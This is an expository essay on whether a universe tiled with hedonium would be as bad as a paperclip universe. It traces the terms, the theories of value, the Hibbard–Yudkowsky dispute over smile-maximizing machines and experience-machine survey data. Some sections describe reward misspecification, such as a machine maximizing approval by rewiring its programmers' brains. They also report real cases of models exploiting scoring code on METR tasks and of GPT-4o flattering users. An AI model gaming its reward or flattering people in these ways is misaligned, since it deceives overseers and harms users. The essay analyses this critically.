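# The charge that a universe of pure bliss would be as bad as a universe of paperclips

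## What hedonium is and why it is compared to paperclips

Hedonium is an imagined kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It comes up in discussions of the very distant future, and especially of artificial intelligence, because a powerful enough civilization or machine might turn most of the matter within its reach into a single product. If that product were hedonium, stars and planets would become a vast number of small, similar units, each in intense bliss. Nothing would feel pain, but nobody would have a friend, hear a joke or learn anything. If the product were paperclips, the universe would contain bent wire, perhaps some of the machinery used to bend it, and no experience of any kind.

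Almost everyone regards the paperclip universe as a total loss. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse) think the universe of bliss would be about as bad. A classical utilitarian, who judges outcomes by their total pleasure minus pain, may think it the best possible outcome. They can agree on every physical fact about such a future and still disagree about nearly all of its value. The quantities involved are enormous. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies.

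### The words and where they come from

People define hedonium in two ways. The *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes it as whatever arrangement of the universe's resources is best for producing pleasurable experience. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describe it as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in constant supreme bliss. The second definition makes hedonium uniform and simple by definition, but the first leaves open what the best arrangement would look like, and it might be neither uniform nor simple.

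"As much pleasure as possible" means the largest total. Knutsson (2017) stresses that this need not mean the most intense pleasure, since a utilitarian would prefer hardware that produced milder pleasure but a larger total. He also doubts that anyone has shown that pleasure and pain come in quantities that can be added and subtracted. If they don't, it is unclear what a maximum of pleasure would be, which is a problem for the utilitarian whether or not anyone builds hedonium.

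The EA Forum credits the word "hedonium" to the researcher Carl Shulman, who used it in a March 2012 blog essay on whether pleasure and pain take the same amount of energy to produce. According to the edit history of the EA Forum entry, the essay also defined "dolorium", the equivalent for pain.

The word "orgasmium" is older than "hedonium". It was the original title of the LessWrong entry, and Vladimir Nesov, one of the site's editors, replied to a complaint about it on the LessWrong discussion page on 19 January 2011. The complaint was that orgasmium shouldn't redirect to "utilitronium", because utilitronium serves its maker's goals and need not feel anything, while orgasmium itself has the experience. The page has no attribution for the word.

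Utilitronium is a broader term than hedonium. It means matter optimized for whatever its maker counts as good. The term was modelled on "computronium", matter optimized for computing. The page history at LessWrong (2010) shows that a user called PeerInfinity started an entry for it on 7 June 2010, remarking that the idea had already come up in comments on the site. An early draft gave two examples. For an AI built to maximize paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips; for a classical utilitarian, it is probably computronium running minds at the highest pleasure a mind can have. The utilitarian example had been removed by July, but the paperclip example is still in the Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry. The pairing of bliss with paperclips therefore goes back at least to 2010, although it then illustrated only that different maximizers favour different kinds of matter. This report uses "utilitronium"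 to mean hedonium only where the utilitarian counts pleasure as the good.

The same 2010 page linked to an entry on the "utilitronium shockwave", so that phrase is at least as old. Its best-known user is David Pearce, a British philosopher who argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), Pearce uses "shockwave" for a hypothetical obligation to launch von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves, and have them convert matter at close to the speed of light across our galaxy, then its cluster, then its supercluster. He distinguishes this from wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own reward circuits. A wirehead, as he points out in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), does not want to turn others into wireheads, so a shockwave would have to be a deliberate project.

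### The theories behind the dispute

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It would be a danger to people because they are made of matter it could use and might try to switch it off, not because it hates them. The example depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine's intelligence is no evidence that its goal is worthwhile, and a very intelligent paperclip maximizer won't come to see that paperclips are pointless. Likewise, a pleasure maximizer wouldn't start caring about friendship as it became more intelligent.

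Philosophers call something a terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Money is the usual example of something that is not a terminal value, because it is worth having only for what it can buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines the simplest form of hedonism about value as the thesis that a thing has terminal value if and only if it is an instance of pleasure, and disvalue if and only if it is an instance of pain or displeasure. On this view, knowledge and friendship matter only for the pleasure they contain or cause. Classical utilitarianism adds that total value is the sum of all pleasure minus the sum of all pain, regardless of who feels them.

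Psychological hedonism is the separate claim that only pleasure and pain motivate us. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, asserted both. One can hold either without the other, and a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with bliss needs only the claim about value.

Pluralists think that several things are good in themselves. Pummer (2017) notes that most of them count pleasure among these, and disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only one. The comparison with paperclips makes this easy to forget, because nobody thinks paperclips are good in themselves. "Complexity of value" is the related claim that what humans value doesn't reduce to any one simple quantity.

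The desire theory of welfare holds instead that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. Whether hedonium is good on this theory depends on the desires involved. A unit of hedonium that wanted only its own bliss would have everything it wanted, but a unit with no desires would gain nothing from its bliss, however good it felt. If other people's desires count too, hedonium would also frustrate those who wanted the stars used for something else.

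Whether hedonium could exist in its simplest form depends partly on what pleasure is. Some philosophers hold that pleasure is just a kind of feeling. Others, following Franz Brentano, hold that it is always directed at something, as when someone delights in the day. A tiny mind with nothing in it but bliss makes sense on the first view, but on the second, each unit must have something to enjoy and so must be a somewhat richer mind than the word "homogeneous" suggests.

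### The charge as an argument

Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent that maximized pleasure would tile the universe with uniform bliss.
2. Such a universe would lack most of what humans value.
3. A universe lacking those things is worth almost nothing.
4. A universe of paperclips is also worth almost nothing, so the universe of bliss is about as bad.

"Tiling" in premise 1 means filling all reachable space with copies of one small pattern. The reason to expect tiling is that it yields the most pleasure from a given amount of resources. If each possible pattern uses some amount *r* of resources and yields some amount *h* of pleasure, and the patterns don't affect one another, then total resources *R* can yield at most *R* multiplied by the highest available ratio *h*/*r*. Building the pattern with that ratio over and over achieves this maximum. The same calculation applies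 to paperclips. The calculation fails for someone who thinks the thousandth copy of an experience adds less than the first, which is why the Alignment Forum's contributors hold that no uniform arrangement of matter is best for more complex values.

The calculation doesn't determine how large the winning pattern is. *The Biointelligence Explosion* leaves open, even for a classical utilitarian, whether "Jupiter minds" with sublime experiences would be preferable to the greatest possible abundance of micro-bliss. The case of the butterfly on a loop is about what a pleasure maximizer would build, so it tests this part of premise 1. The case of the smile-maximizing machine tests the earlier assumption that a machine aimed at happiness would produce any happiness.

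Premise 2 is a claim about what people value. A hedonist may reply that we only think we value discovery or friendship for their own sakes, and that we actually want the feelings they give us. The case of the pill that feels like discovery addresses that reply.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which doesn't follow from premise 2. Suppose that ten things are good in themselves and that hedonium supplies a huge amount of one of them. On an additive view, each good counts separately, so the universe of bliss could still be worth a great deal. On a conjunctive view, the whole is worth little if any one good is missing, just as a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. The fragility thesis, which says that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth, requires something closer to the conjunctive view. The case of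 the best moment replayed forever tests that view. The case of the genie that copies one blissful mind tests a narrower reason for premise 3, that sameness by itself deprives a universe of value.

The comparison in step 4 is open to question because bliss seems to matter to whoever feels it, whereas paperclips matter only to the machine that maximizes them. Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist most closely associated with the claim that human value is complex and fragile, disagree about whether that difference is deep or only looks deep to humans.

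### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who compare hedonium to paperclips mean different things by it, and the differences are large enough to change what one should do. To compare their views, we can score the paperclip universe at 0 and the best possible future at 100.

The strongest claim is that hedonium, like paperclips, is worth nothing. Sotala and Gloor use the term "value extinction" for a future that an AI runs on values all present-day humans would consider worthless. Taken literally, this definition excludes hedonium, because some people alive today are classical utilitarians, who don't consider it worthless. Anyone who wants to count hedonium as value extinction has to argue that these people are wrong about what is valuable or about what they themselves value.

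A weaker claim is that hedonium is worth something but far less than the best future, say 1 on a scale where paperclips are worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. Hedonium is then still "about as bad" as paperclips in terms of what is lost, since the losses are 99 and 100. But the two claims imply different choices if one could trade certain hedonium for a gamble between the best future and paperclips. If hedonium is worth 0, one should accept any chance of the best future, however small. If it is worth 1, the trade makes sense only when that chance is better than one in a hundred. Because the scale covers so many minds, 1 may also be far more than everything of value that has happened on Earth so far.

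The weakest claim is that most people do not want hedonium. Pearce grants this, writing that the prospect "leaves almost everyone cold". He suspects that one reason is the anticipated loss of self, since the bliss intuitively wouldn't be mine if my matter became utilitronium. He counters that people rarely complain of an orgasm lasting too long, even though they lose their sense of self during it. The comparison is not very close, since people expect to get the self back afterwards. But on his explanation, people's coldness may come from concern for their own survival, in which case it is little evidence of what the bliss would be worth.

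A classical utilitarian can consistently accept that hedonium is unpopular. To draw a conclusion about its worth from its unpopularity, a critic needs a further premise, such as that the value of a future depends on what people would want after careful reflection. According to LessWrong, those who dislike the prospect make the more modest argument that its undesirability is evidence that our terminal values don't all reduce to happiness. This argument supports premise 2 but doesn't address premise 3.

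### Two routes to hedonium

The universe could be filled with bliss by mistake. Someone might program an AI to "maximize happiness", meaning roughly that people should flourish, and the AI might fill the universe with bliss because the wording allows it. The LessWrong essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* replies to people who think that programming a superintelligence to maximize pleasure would make it friendly. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue more generally in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that human values are complex and hard to specify. One could object to the mistake without relying on any theory of value, simply because nobody asked for this outcome, and the objection would hold even if the result turned out, by luck, to be wonderful.

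It could also happen by choice. Pearce writes that the classical utilitarian "seems ethically committed" to converting all accessible matter, and to working towards this now even if the technology is millennia away, because a utilitarian can't discount future pleasure merely for being far off. He acknowledges that the conversion would mean the extinction of intelligent life. He also says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must instead work for "gradients of intelligent bliss", meaning minds whose moods still rise and fall with events but never drop as low as the best moments people have today. His reason is that uniform bliss is inconsistent with intelligent agency, because a mind that feels equally wonderful whatever happens has lost the signals it needs to act well.

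If people choose hedonium knowing what it is, the complaint about a badly stated goal no longer applies. We still have to ask what hedonium is worth and what the choosers may do to everyone who would refuse it. The case of the hedonium wave that reaches Earth tests whether the second question explains most of the horror. If so, the numbered argument would be wrong about where the fault lies. The case of the galaxy kept back removes the conflict by leaving the refusers somewhere to live, so we can consider how much each side would still lose in the other's best future. The answer bears directly on the words "about as bad" in step 4.

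## The smile-maximizing machine: aiming at happiness and missing

The best-known example of a machine that aims at happiness and produces something else comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard argued that rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics would fail to restrain a very intelligent machine, because rules are ambiguous and the machine could look for loopholes. He wanted engineers to give machines something like love for people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the reward that shaped their behaviour. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these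 predictions would count towards the reward.

Hibbard himself recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore warned against reducing its values to a single number and offered a mother's love for each of her children as the model. Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail anyway. He objected on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003 that "euphoride", evidently an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy the machine's definition of happiness, as would quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that any truly intelligent machine would form a model of the world in which happiness went with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

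By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's hard-wired values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard (2006) replied on 5 June that this assumed an incompetent version of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that read faces better than people do and wouldn't mistake a molecular drawing for one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a human face.

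The reference list of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) dates Hibbard's message to 2004, but that is the year of a revised proposal, which Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to criticize instead. In the revised version, the machine never stops learning what human happiness is, guided by people's agreement or disagreement.

### Why a good recognizer can still fail

Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. A computer can tell two images apart by comparing them pixel by pixel. But to decide whether both should count as smiles, it needs to know what somebody wanted, and that information isn't in the images.

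Labelled examples supply only some of it. Suppose there are *N* possible images and people have labelled *m* of them as "smile" or "not a smile". Then 2^(*N*−*m*) ways of sorting all the images agree with every label, and exactly half of them classify any given unlabelled image as a smile. *N* is enormous: Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Magical Categories* that there are 2^65,536 black-and-white images just 256 pixels on a side. A learning algorithm can generalize beyond its labelled examples only because it favours some ways of sorting over others, usually simpler ones, and the one it learns may differ from ours on images nobody has labelled.

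The same essay illustrates the problem with a US Army story that Yudkowsky warns may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. A bigger network would have done no better, because sorting by weather fit the researchers' photographs as well as sorting by tanks did.

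Hibbard's machine would pass its early tests in the same way. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so smiles and happiness would rise together and its makers would think the method worked. Yudkowsky gives this account in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). The trouble starts when the machine can rearrange matter at will, because it would then choose among arrangements unlike anything in its training and pick whichever scored highest for the resources used. That kind of search tends to find objects that the recognizer scores highly by mistake, since they don't need food, housing or company.

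Rough arithmetic shows how small the mistake can be. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, enough for 7 × 10^24 molecular smileys of a thousand atoms each. If the machine adds up the scores of everything it recognizes, and each smiley scores only a billionth as much as a human smile, the smileys would still outscore the person by a factor of 7 × 10^15. So the machine needn't be "fooled" in Hibbard's sense, because it could rate each smiley as an extremely poor smile and still fill the galaxy with them.

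In his second message of the 2006 exchange, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to consider a stronger design, which would combine people's happiness in a way that gave the machine no reason simply to increase their number, such as averaging it instead of adding it up. But averaging still rewards adding minds that are happier than the average, if the machine counts them as people. With ten billion people at 7 out of 10, building ninety billion minds at 10 out of 10 would raise the average to 9.7 without making anyone already alive better off.

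Hibbard's more promising answer, on 15 June, was about the labels. He argued that people mostly agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. All or nearly all people agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. Yudkowsky had already objected that this only moves the problem, since the machine could now build tiny loudspeakers that voiced agreement. In the 2011 paper he adds that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers' brains.

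Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds this absurd. He asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. I think the answer depends on the design, and the two men have different designs in mind. If the machine needs approval for every action, it needs approval for the rewiring too, and the programmers will refuse. But if the machine is built to maximize approval, rewiring them is one more way to get it. Loosemore has a good case that such disasters are avoidable, but he calls them logically incoherent, and a machine that maximizes approval would involve no contradiction.

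### Missing happiness and hitting it

A galaxy of molecular smileys contains no happiness because nothing in it feels anything, so a classical utilitarian would give it the same value as a galaxy of paperclips. Teaching the machine to recognize smiles more accurately doesn't change this. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines that Hibbard succeeds in teaching a machine exactly which facial expressions count as smiles. The machine then wires a human face into a permanent smile and starts copying it. It has the right concept of a smile, but a smile is only a sign of happiness and can exist without it.

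In both cases, the attempt to produce happiness missed its target. Neither failure is evidence about whether happiness was the right target, so the smiley galaxy can't support the claim that a universe of bliss would be worthless. If anything, people who use that galaxy as an example of a happiness machine going wrong are relying on its lack of happiness to explain why it is bad.

Hibbard's later criticism of his own idea comes closer to the hedonium case. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejects the smiley argument, and calls it moot because he had found what he considers the true error. By then he had restated the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he concedes that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The modified people might be delighted with their lives. A hedonist who condemns the smileys without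 hesitation would have to ask how these people felt, and might conclude that the machine had done well. But they might also report satisfaction while feeling very little, in which case the machine would again have failed to produce happiness.

Writers on both sides have blurred this difference. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection put the bliss drug and the mannequins in one sentence, although the drug would produce happiness and the mannequins wouldn't. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* entry warns that a poorly constructed AI might turn us into "blobs of perpetual orgasm", presenting bliss itself as the malfunction. Loosemore, who wants to dismiss the whole class of scenarios, groups the smileys with a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip and one that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

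The 2011 paper circulated under a longer title, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, which invites the same confusion. Its main examples include smiley faces, which show that a simple training signal can lead to a worthless future. But someone whose whole theory of value was "pleasure is good" would also consider that future worthless. A value can be simple to state and still very hard to convey to a machine, so the difficulty of conveying it doesn't show that human values are complex.

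### What language models know about human values

Hibbard was closer to the truth than his critics expected about whether machines could learn the distinctions people make. A current language model can explain why a galaxy of microscopic smiley faces wouldn't be a happy place, and it can do the same for wired-up faces and people in jars. Models learned these distinctions largely by being trained to predict human writing, which contains far more about what people care about than any set of labelled photographs. *Magical Categories* had mocked the hope that a neural network could learn such things from examples, comparing it to training a network on won and lost games of chess and expecting it to play. By 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo included a network, trained on human games of Go and then on games against itself, that could beat a strong Go program without looking ahead.

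Knowing what people value is still different from acting on it. A con artist, for example, needs to know what the victim wants in order to cheat him. Likewise, the knowledge a machine uses to predict our reactions need not determine its choices, and training can improve its predictions without changing how it chooses. Yudkowsky made a related point in his first reply of June 2006, where he wrote that the machine is its code, so it doesn't read the code as instructions it can send back if they seem mistaken. If the machine's choices depend on a crude measure of happiness, understanding happiness better will help it predict that we would object, but won't by itself give it a reason to stop.

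This gap has appeared in real systems. In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models sometimes cheated on its programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, and showed awareness that users didn't want the cheating. Their training had rewarded high scores, and that apparently influenced their behavior more than their knowledge of what users intended.

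Two months earlier, in a case closer to Hibbard's proposal, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. A thumbs-up, like a smile, usually means that somebody is pleased, but a system can learn to get one in ways that don't benefit the person. These were small failures that people noticed and corrected. They show that a model can describe human wishes accurately and still act against them, though not how a far more powerful system would behave.

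Hedonium also exposes a limit in Hibbard's appeal to consensus. He claimed only that a machine would agree with people where people agree with each other. People agree about smileys, but classical utilitarians disagree with almost everyone else about a universe of bliss. A model that had learned human opinion perfectly would have learned that disagreement too.

### Hedonium by accident and by choice

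A machine could fill the universe with hedonium by mistake only if it identified pleasure correctly despite getting nearly everything else wrong. Its measure of happiness would have to keep tracking real feeling in tiny artificial minds unlike any in its training. Nobody can confidently label examples of such minds, because there is no agreed test for which physical systems feel pleasure. *Magical Categories* mentions a tiny agent with a "happiness counter" set to a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). If the counter is only a number in memory, a galaxy of these agents contains no more joy than a galaxy of smileys, though the machine might give it the highest possible happiness score.

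A botched attempt to maximize happiness therefore seems more likely to produce counterfeit hedonium than the real thing. The main exception is a machine that works on human brains, which we already know can feel pleasure, as in the jar scenario or Hibbard's 2012 confession. Better knowledge of human values would make both accidents less likely if engineers could also get machines to act on it, since a machine that did what people meant by "make us happy" would not put them in jars.

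People could still build hedonium on purpose. They too would have to make sure that the machine produced real happiness, and they would have more reason than anyone to worry about counterfeits, since a galaxy of unfeeling happiness counters would be worthless by their own standards. But a pluralist who wanted to fill the galaxy with friendship and discovery would likewise have to make sure that those were real. If the engineers succeeded and every unit felt exactly the bliss they intended, anyone who still called the result worthless would have to argue that happiness is not all we value.

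## The pill that feels like discovery: whether happiness is all we value

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* opens with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't voluntarily take one. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than scientific work that the work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He goes on to argue in the essay that happiness isn't the only thing he values.

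Stock's pill tests the hedonist reply that all we want from discovery is the feeling. The pill supplies the feeling without any discovery, so if Yudkowsky wanted only the feeling, he would have no reason to turn down a stronger dose of it.

Yudkowsky asks whether the things that make us happy are worth anything apart from the happiness they bring. He is challenging more than selfishness, since someone who cares equally about everybody's happiness may still believe that nothing else matters.

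### From one refusal to many values

Yudkowsky first answers two reasons people give for thinking that happiness is all we value. One is that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about something else. Legislators did so when they outlawed oral sex, but that shows only that they were wrong about oral sex. The other is that what we do tends to make us happy. This is true, but happiness needn't be why we do it. When Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants the pain to stop, but that needn't be his only reason for taking the pill, or even the main one. To reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts, which is much harder than showing that it is usually present.

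He concedes to the hedonist that he wouldn't value art that nobody ever saw, such as a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences at some point. He concludes that "full value" requires both an objective and a subjective part, such as a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it.

A simple formula captures this. Let *j* be the amount of joy, and let *d* be 1 if the joy comes from a real discovery and 0 if it doesn't. The value is then (*a* + *b* × *d*) × *j*. Art that nobody sees brings no joy, so it is worth nothing. Joy from the pill is worth *a* × *j*, and the same joy from a real discovery is worth (*a* + *b*) × *j*. A hedonist thinks *b* is zero.

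In the formula, if *b* is greater than zero, removing all the joy removes all the value, but the discovery matters whenever there is some joy. Joy can therefore be necessary for value without being the only thing we value, just as a bicycle needs a frame as well as wheels. So even if nothing in art or friendship seems worth wanting once you take out all the joy, it doesn't follow that joy was all we wanted, as a common argument for hedonism concludes.

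It also shows that one can refuse the pill because it lacks something without thinking that the joy it gives is as worthless as a paperclip. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, so that joy in a real discovery is worth ten times as much as the same joy from a pill. A pill eleven times as strong would still be the better choice. Yudkowsky's "never" suggests that for him *a* is close to zero, but his phrase "full value" allows joy by itself to have some value. If it has any, enough bliss could be worth as much as a given amount of discovery.

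By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says he has "a lot of terminal values", including art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship. One refusal can't establish all of these, and he adds two more cases. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the simulated worlds of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with mindless characters, even if they didn't know they were in one. He wouldn't enter a holodeck himself, even if a pill would make him forget that he had. He also values freedom, so he would think less of a future that a hidden puppet master had arranged, even if nobody living in it could tell.

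A simpler theory could account for all three cases. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described a "truth-adjusted" hedonism, on which pleasure counts for more when people take it in something true. A pill user who thinks he has made a discovery is enjoying something that never happened. The holodeck lover enjoys a love that nobody returns, and the puppets enjoy choices that someone else made for them. Truth is the only thing missing in each case. Yudkowsky may well value science and friendship separately, but showing this would take cases where both options are equally real and equally enjoyable, and one has more friendship in it.

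### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar argument 33 years earlier. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a device that could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as evidence that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In a 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

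*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the argument in steps. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality anyway, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake. Philosophers usually add a step from what people value to what is good. A claim about human values doesn't need that step, but it does require that this majority exists and that nothing else better explains its choice.

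The machine also changes much more than a pill would. A scientist who took Stock's pill would keep her friends and her body, but in the machine she would lose both and be wrong about nearly everything around her. But a simulated world could still contain some of the things that hedonists leave out of their account of value. A mathematician in one could prove a real theorem, and if other people shared the simulation, she could make real friends. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog calls the machine objection "a distraction" partly for this reason, since the question is whether anything other than pleasure makes a life better, in a real world or a virtual one.

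### How many people refuse

Philosophers relied for decades on Nozick's guess that his readers would refuse the experience machine before anyone checked whether people would. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) refused the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018 and found that 71% refused.

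Professional philosophers answer in much the same way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. About half the respondents favoured an objective list theory of well-being, which holds that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Far fewer favoured hedonism.

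The philosophers' answers don't deserve much extra weight. Many of them learned about the machine from textbooks that presented it as a refutation of hedonism. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, also found evidence that philosophers aren't immune to the biases that affect other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality in his study had ignored the terms of the scenario or imagined things that weren't in it, compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher said they chose reality because they couldn't ignore "my husband and son".

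### Changing the question

Felipe De Brigard posed the main challenge to Nozick's explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along. The operators apologize for connecting the wrong person, in the wording reproduced by the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022). The students could stay in the machine and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should leave this one.

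Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% of students chose to stay in the machine when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant living as a millionaire in Monaco. When told only that their real lives were nothing like the ones they knew, 59% stayed. De Brigard attributed these choices to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still takes this view and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

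The prison version isn't much of a test, because someone can value reality and still prefer the machine to years in prison. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia's figure for De Brigard's experiment, 13% choosing reality, comes from this version. The Monaco version is more informative, but it doesn't support hedonism. Moving to Monaco would bring both more pleasure and more reality, so a hedonist and Nozick should both expect people to go. Something else kept half of them in the machine. It may have been status quo bias or, as Basil Smith suggested in 2011, a reasonable wish not to lose the people and places they knew. Each group also had only about 24 students, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%.

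Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In his preferred version, students choose for a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. The students had to ignore the effects on Boris's family and say what would be best for Boris. This time 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number out of 82 makes 54.5%. Weijers mentions 77 respondents in a note, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.

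*There's No Place Like Home*, a later set of slides by Weijers (2019), breaks down the rise from Nozick's version to this one. Removing irrelevant details from the scenario added about 16 percentage points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12. Having Boris start out half in and half out, which gave him no single status quo, added another 12. This last change accounted for less than a third of the rise, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

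Rowland points out that the machine offered Boris "vastly more enjoyable" experiences than real life, so people could choose it while believing that reality also had value. In terms of the earlier formula, a person with both *a* and *b* above zero will choose the machine if the extra pleasure is large enough. To find out whether *b* is above zero, Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way and knew the machine was safe. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 73 chose real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

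The Internet Encyclopedia dismisses this result because participants couldn't call the two lives equal, as a hedonist would have wanted to. This seems too harsh, since people with no preference would presumably have split about evenly, and chance would then produce a result as lopsided as 73 out of 81 less than once in a trillion tries. Only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference.

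A better objection is that Rowland's respondents gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true but isn't certain should therefore choose the real life, because it might turn out to be better. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, though possibly very little. Weijers's result suggests that for about half of his students, that weight wasn't enough to outweigh a large gain in pleasure.

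### Pills and absent friends

Hindriks and Douven came closest to testing something like Stock's pill. Only 29% of their participants accepted the machine, but 53% accepted an "experience pill". The Internet Encyclopedia argues that the two offers aren't comparable, since the pill would change how people felt without changing what they perceived. Someone who took it would still live in the real world, with feelings that no longer fitted what was happening. That is a much smaller sacrifice than Yudkowsky had in mind, because Stock's pill would replace scientific work, whereas someone who took the experience pill could still do it. The 53% therefore includes people who might take a pill for pleasure but would refuse to give up discovery for one.

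Weijers's newer results are from Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, who had to pass attention checks. He offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine with no other real people in it, where they would meet improved copies of everyone they liked and have vastly more enjoyable lives. 42% thought that accepting would be best for them, compared with the 16% of students who accepted Nozick's version in 2012. The new wording, the different group and greater familiarity with virtual worlds could all have contributed.

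Weijers then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, where nobody outside could contact them. Acceptance rose to 68%. He concludes that we care more about people than about reality.

That conclusion helps hedonism less than it may seem to. The machine contained the same delightful copies in both versions, and the only change was whether the real friends were still outside. A hedonist has no reason to prefer a real friend to a copy who is better company, yet the presence of real friends made a difference of 26 points. Some of that difference may have come from worry about leaving them behind, which participants had been told to ignore. The rest looks like the kind of value Yudkowsky had in mind when he objected to falling in love with mindless characters. In addition, 32% of participants chose reality even when everyone close to them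 was gone.

"By most human values" is therefore a fair description in the sense that most people in these studies give some weight to reality or to real relationships, beyond the pleasure involved. It is much less clear that most would give up a great deal of pleasure for them. Apart from the philosophers, the participants were mostly students and American online workers, so the results are weak evidence about the values of most humans.

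### The hedonist reply

Some hedonists reply to these results by denying that people care about reality for its own sake. Others accept that people do, but argue that they are mistaken. Only the first reply conflicts with the claim that hedonium lacks much of what people value.

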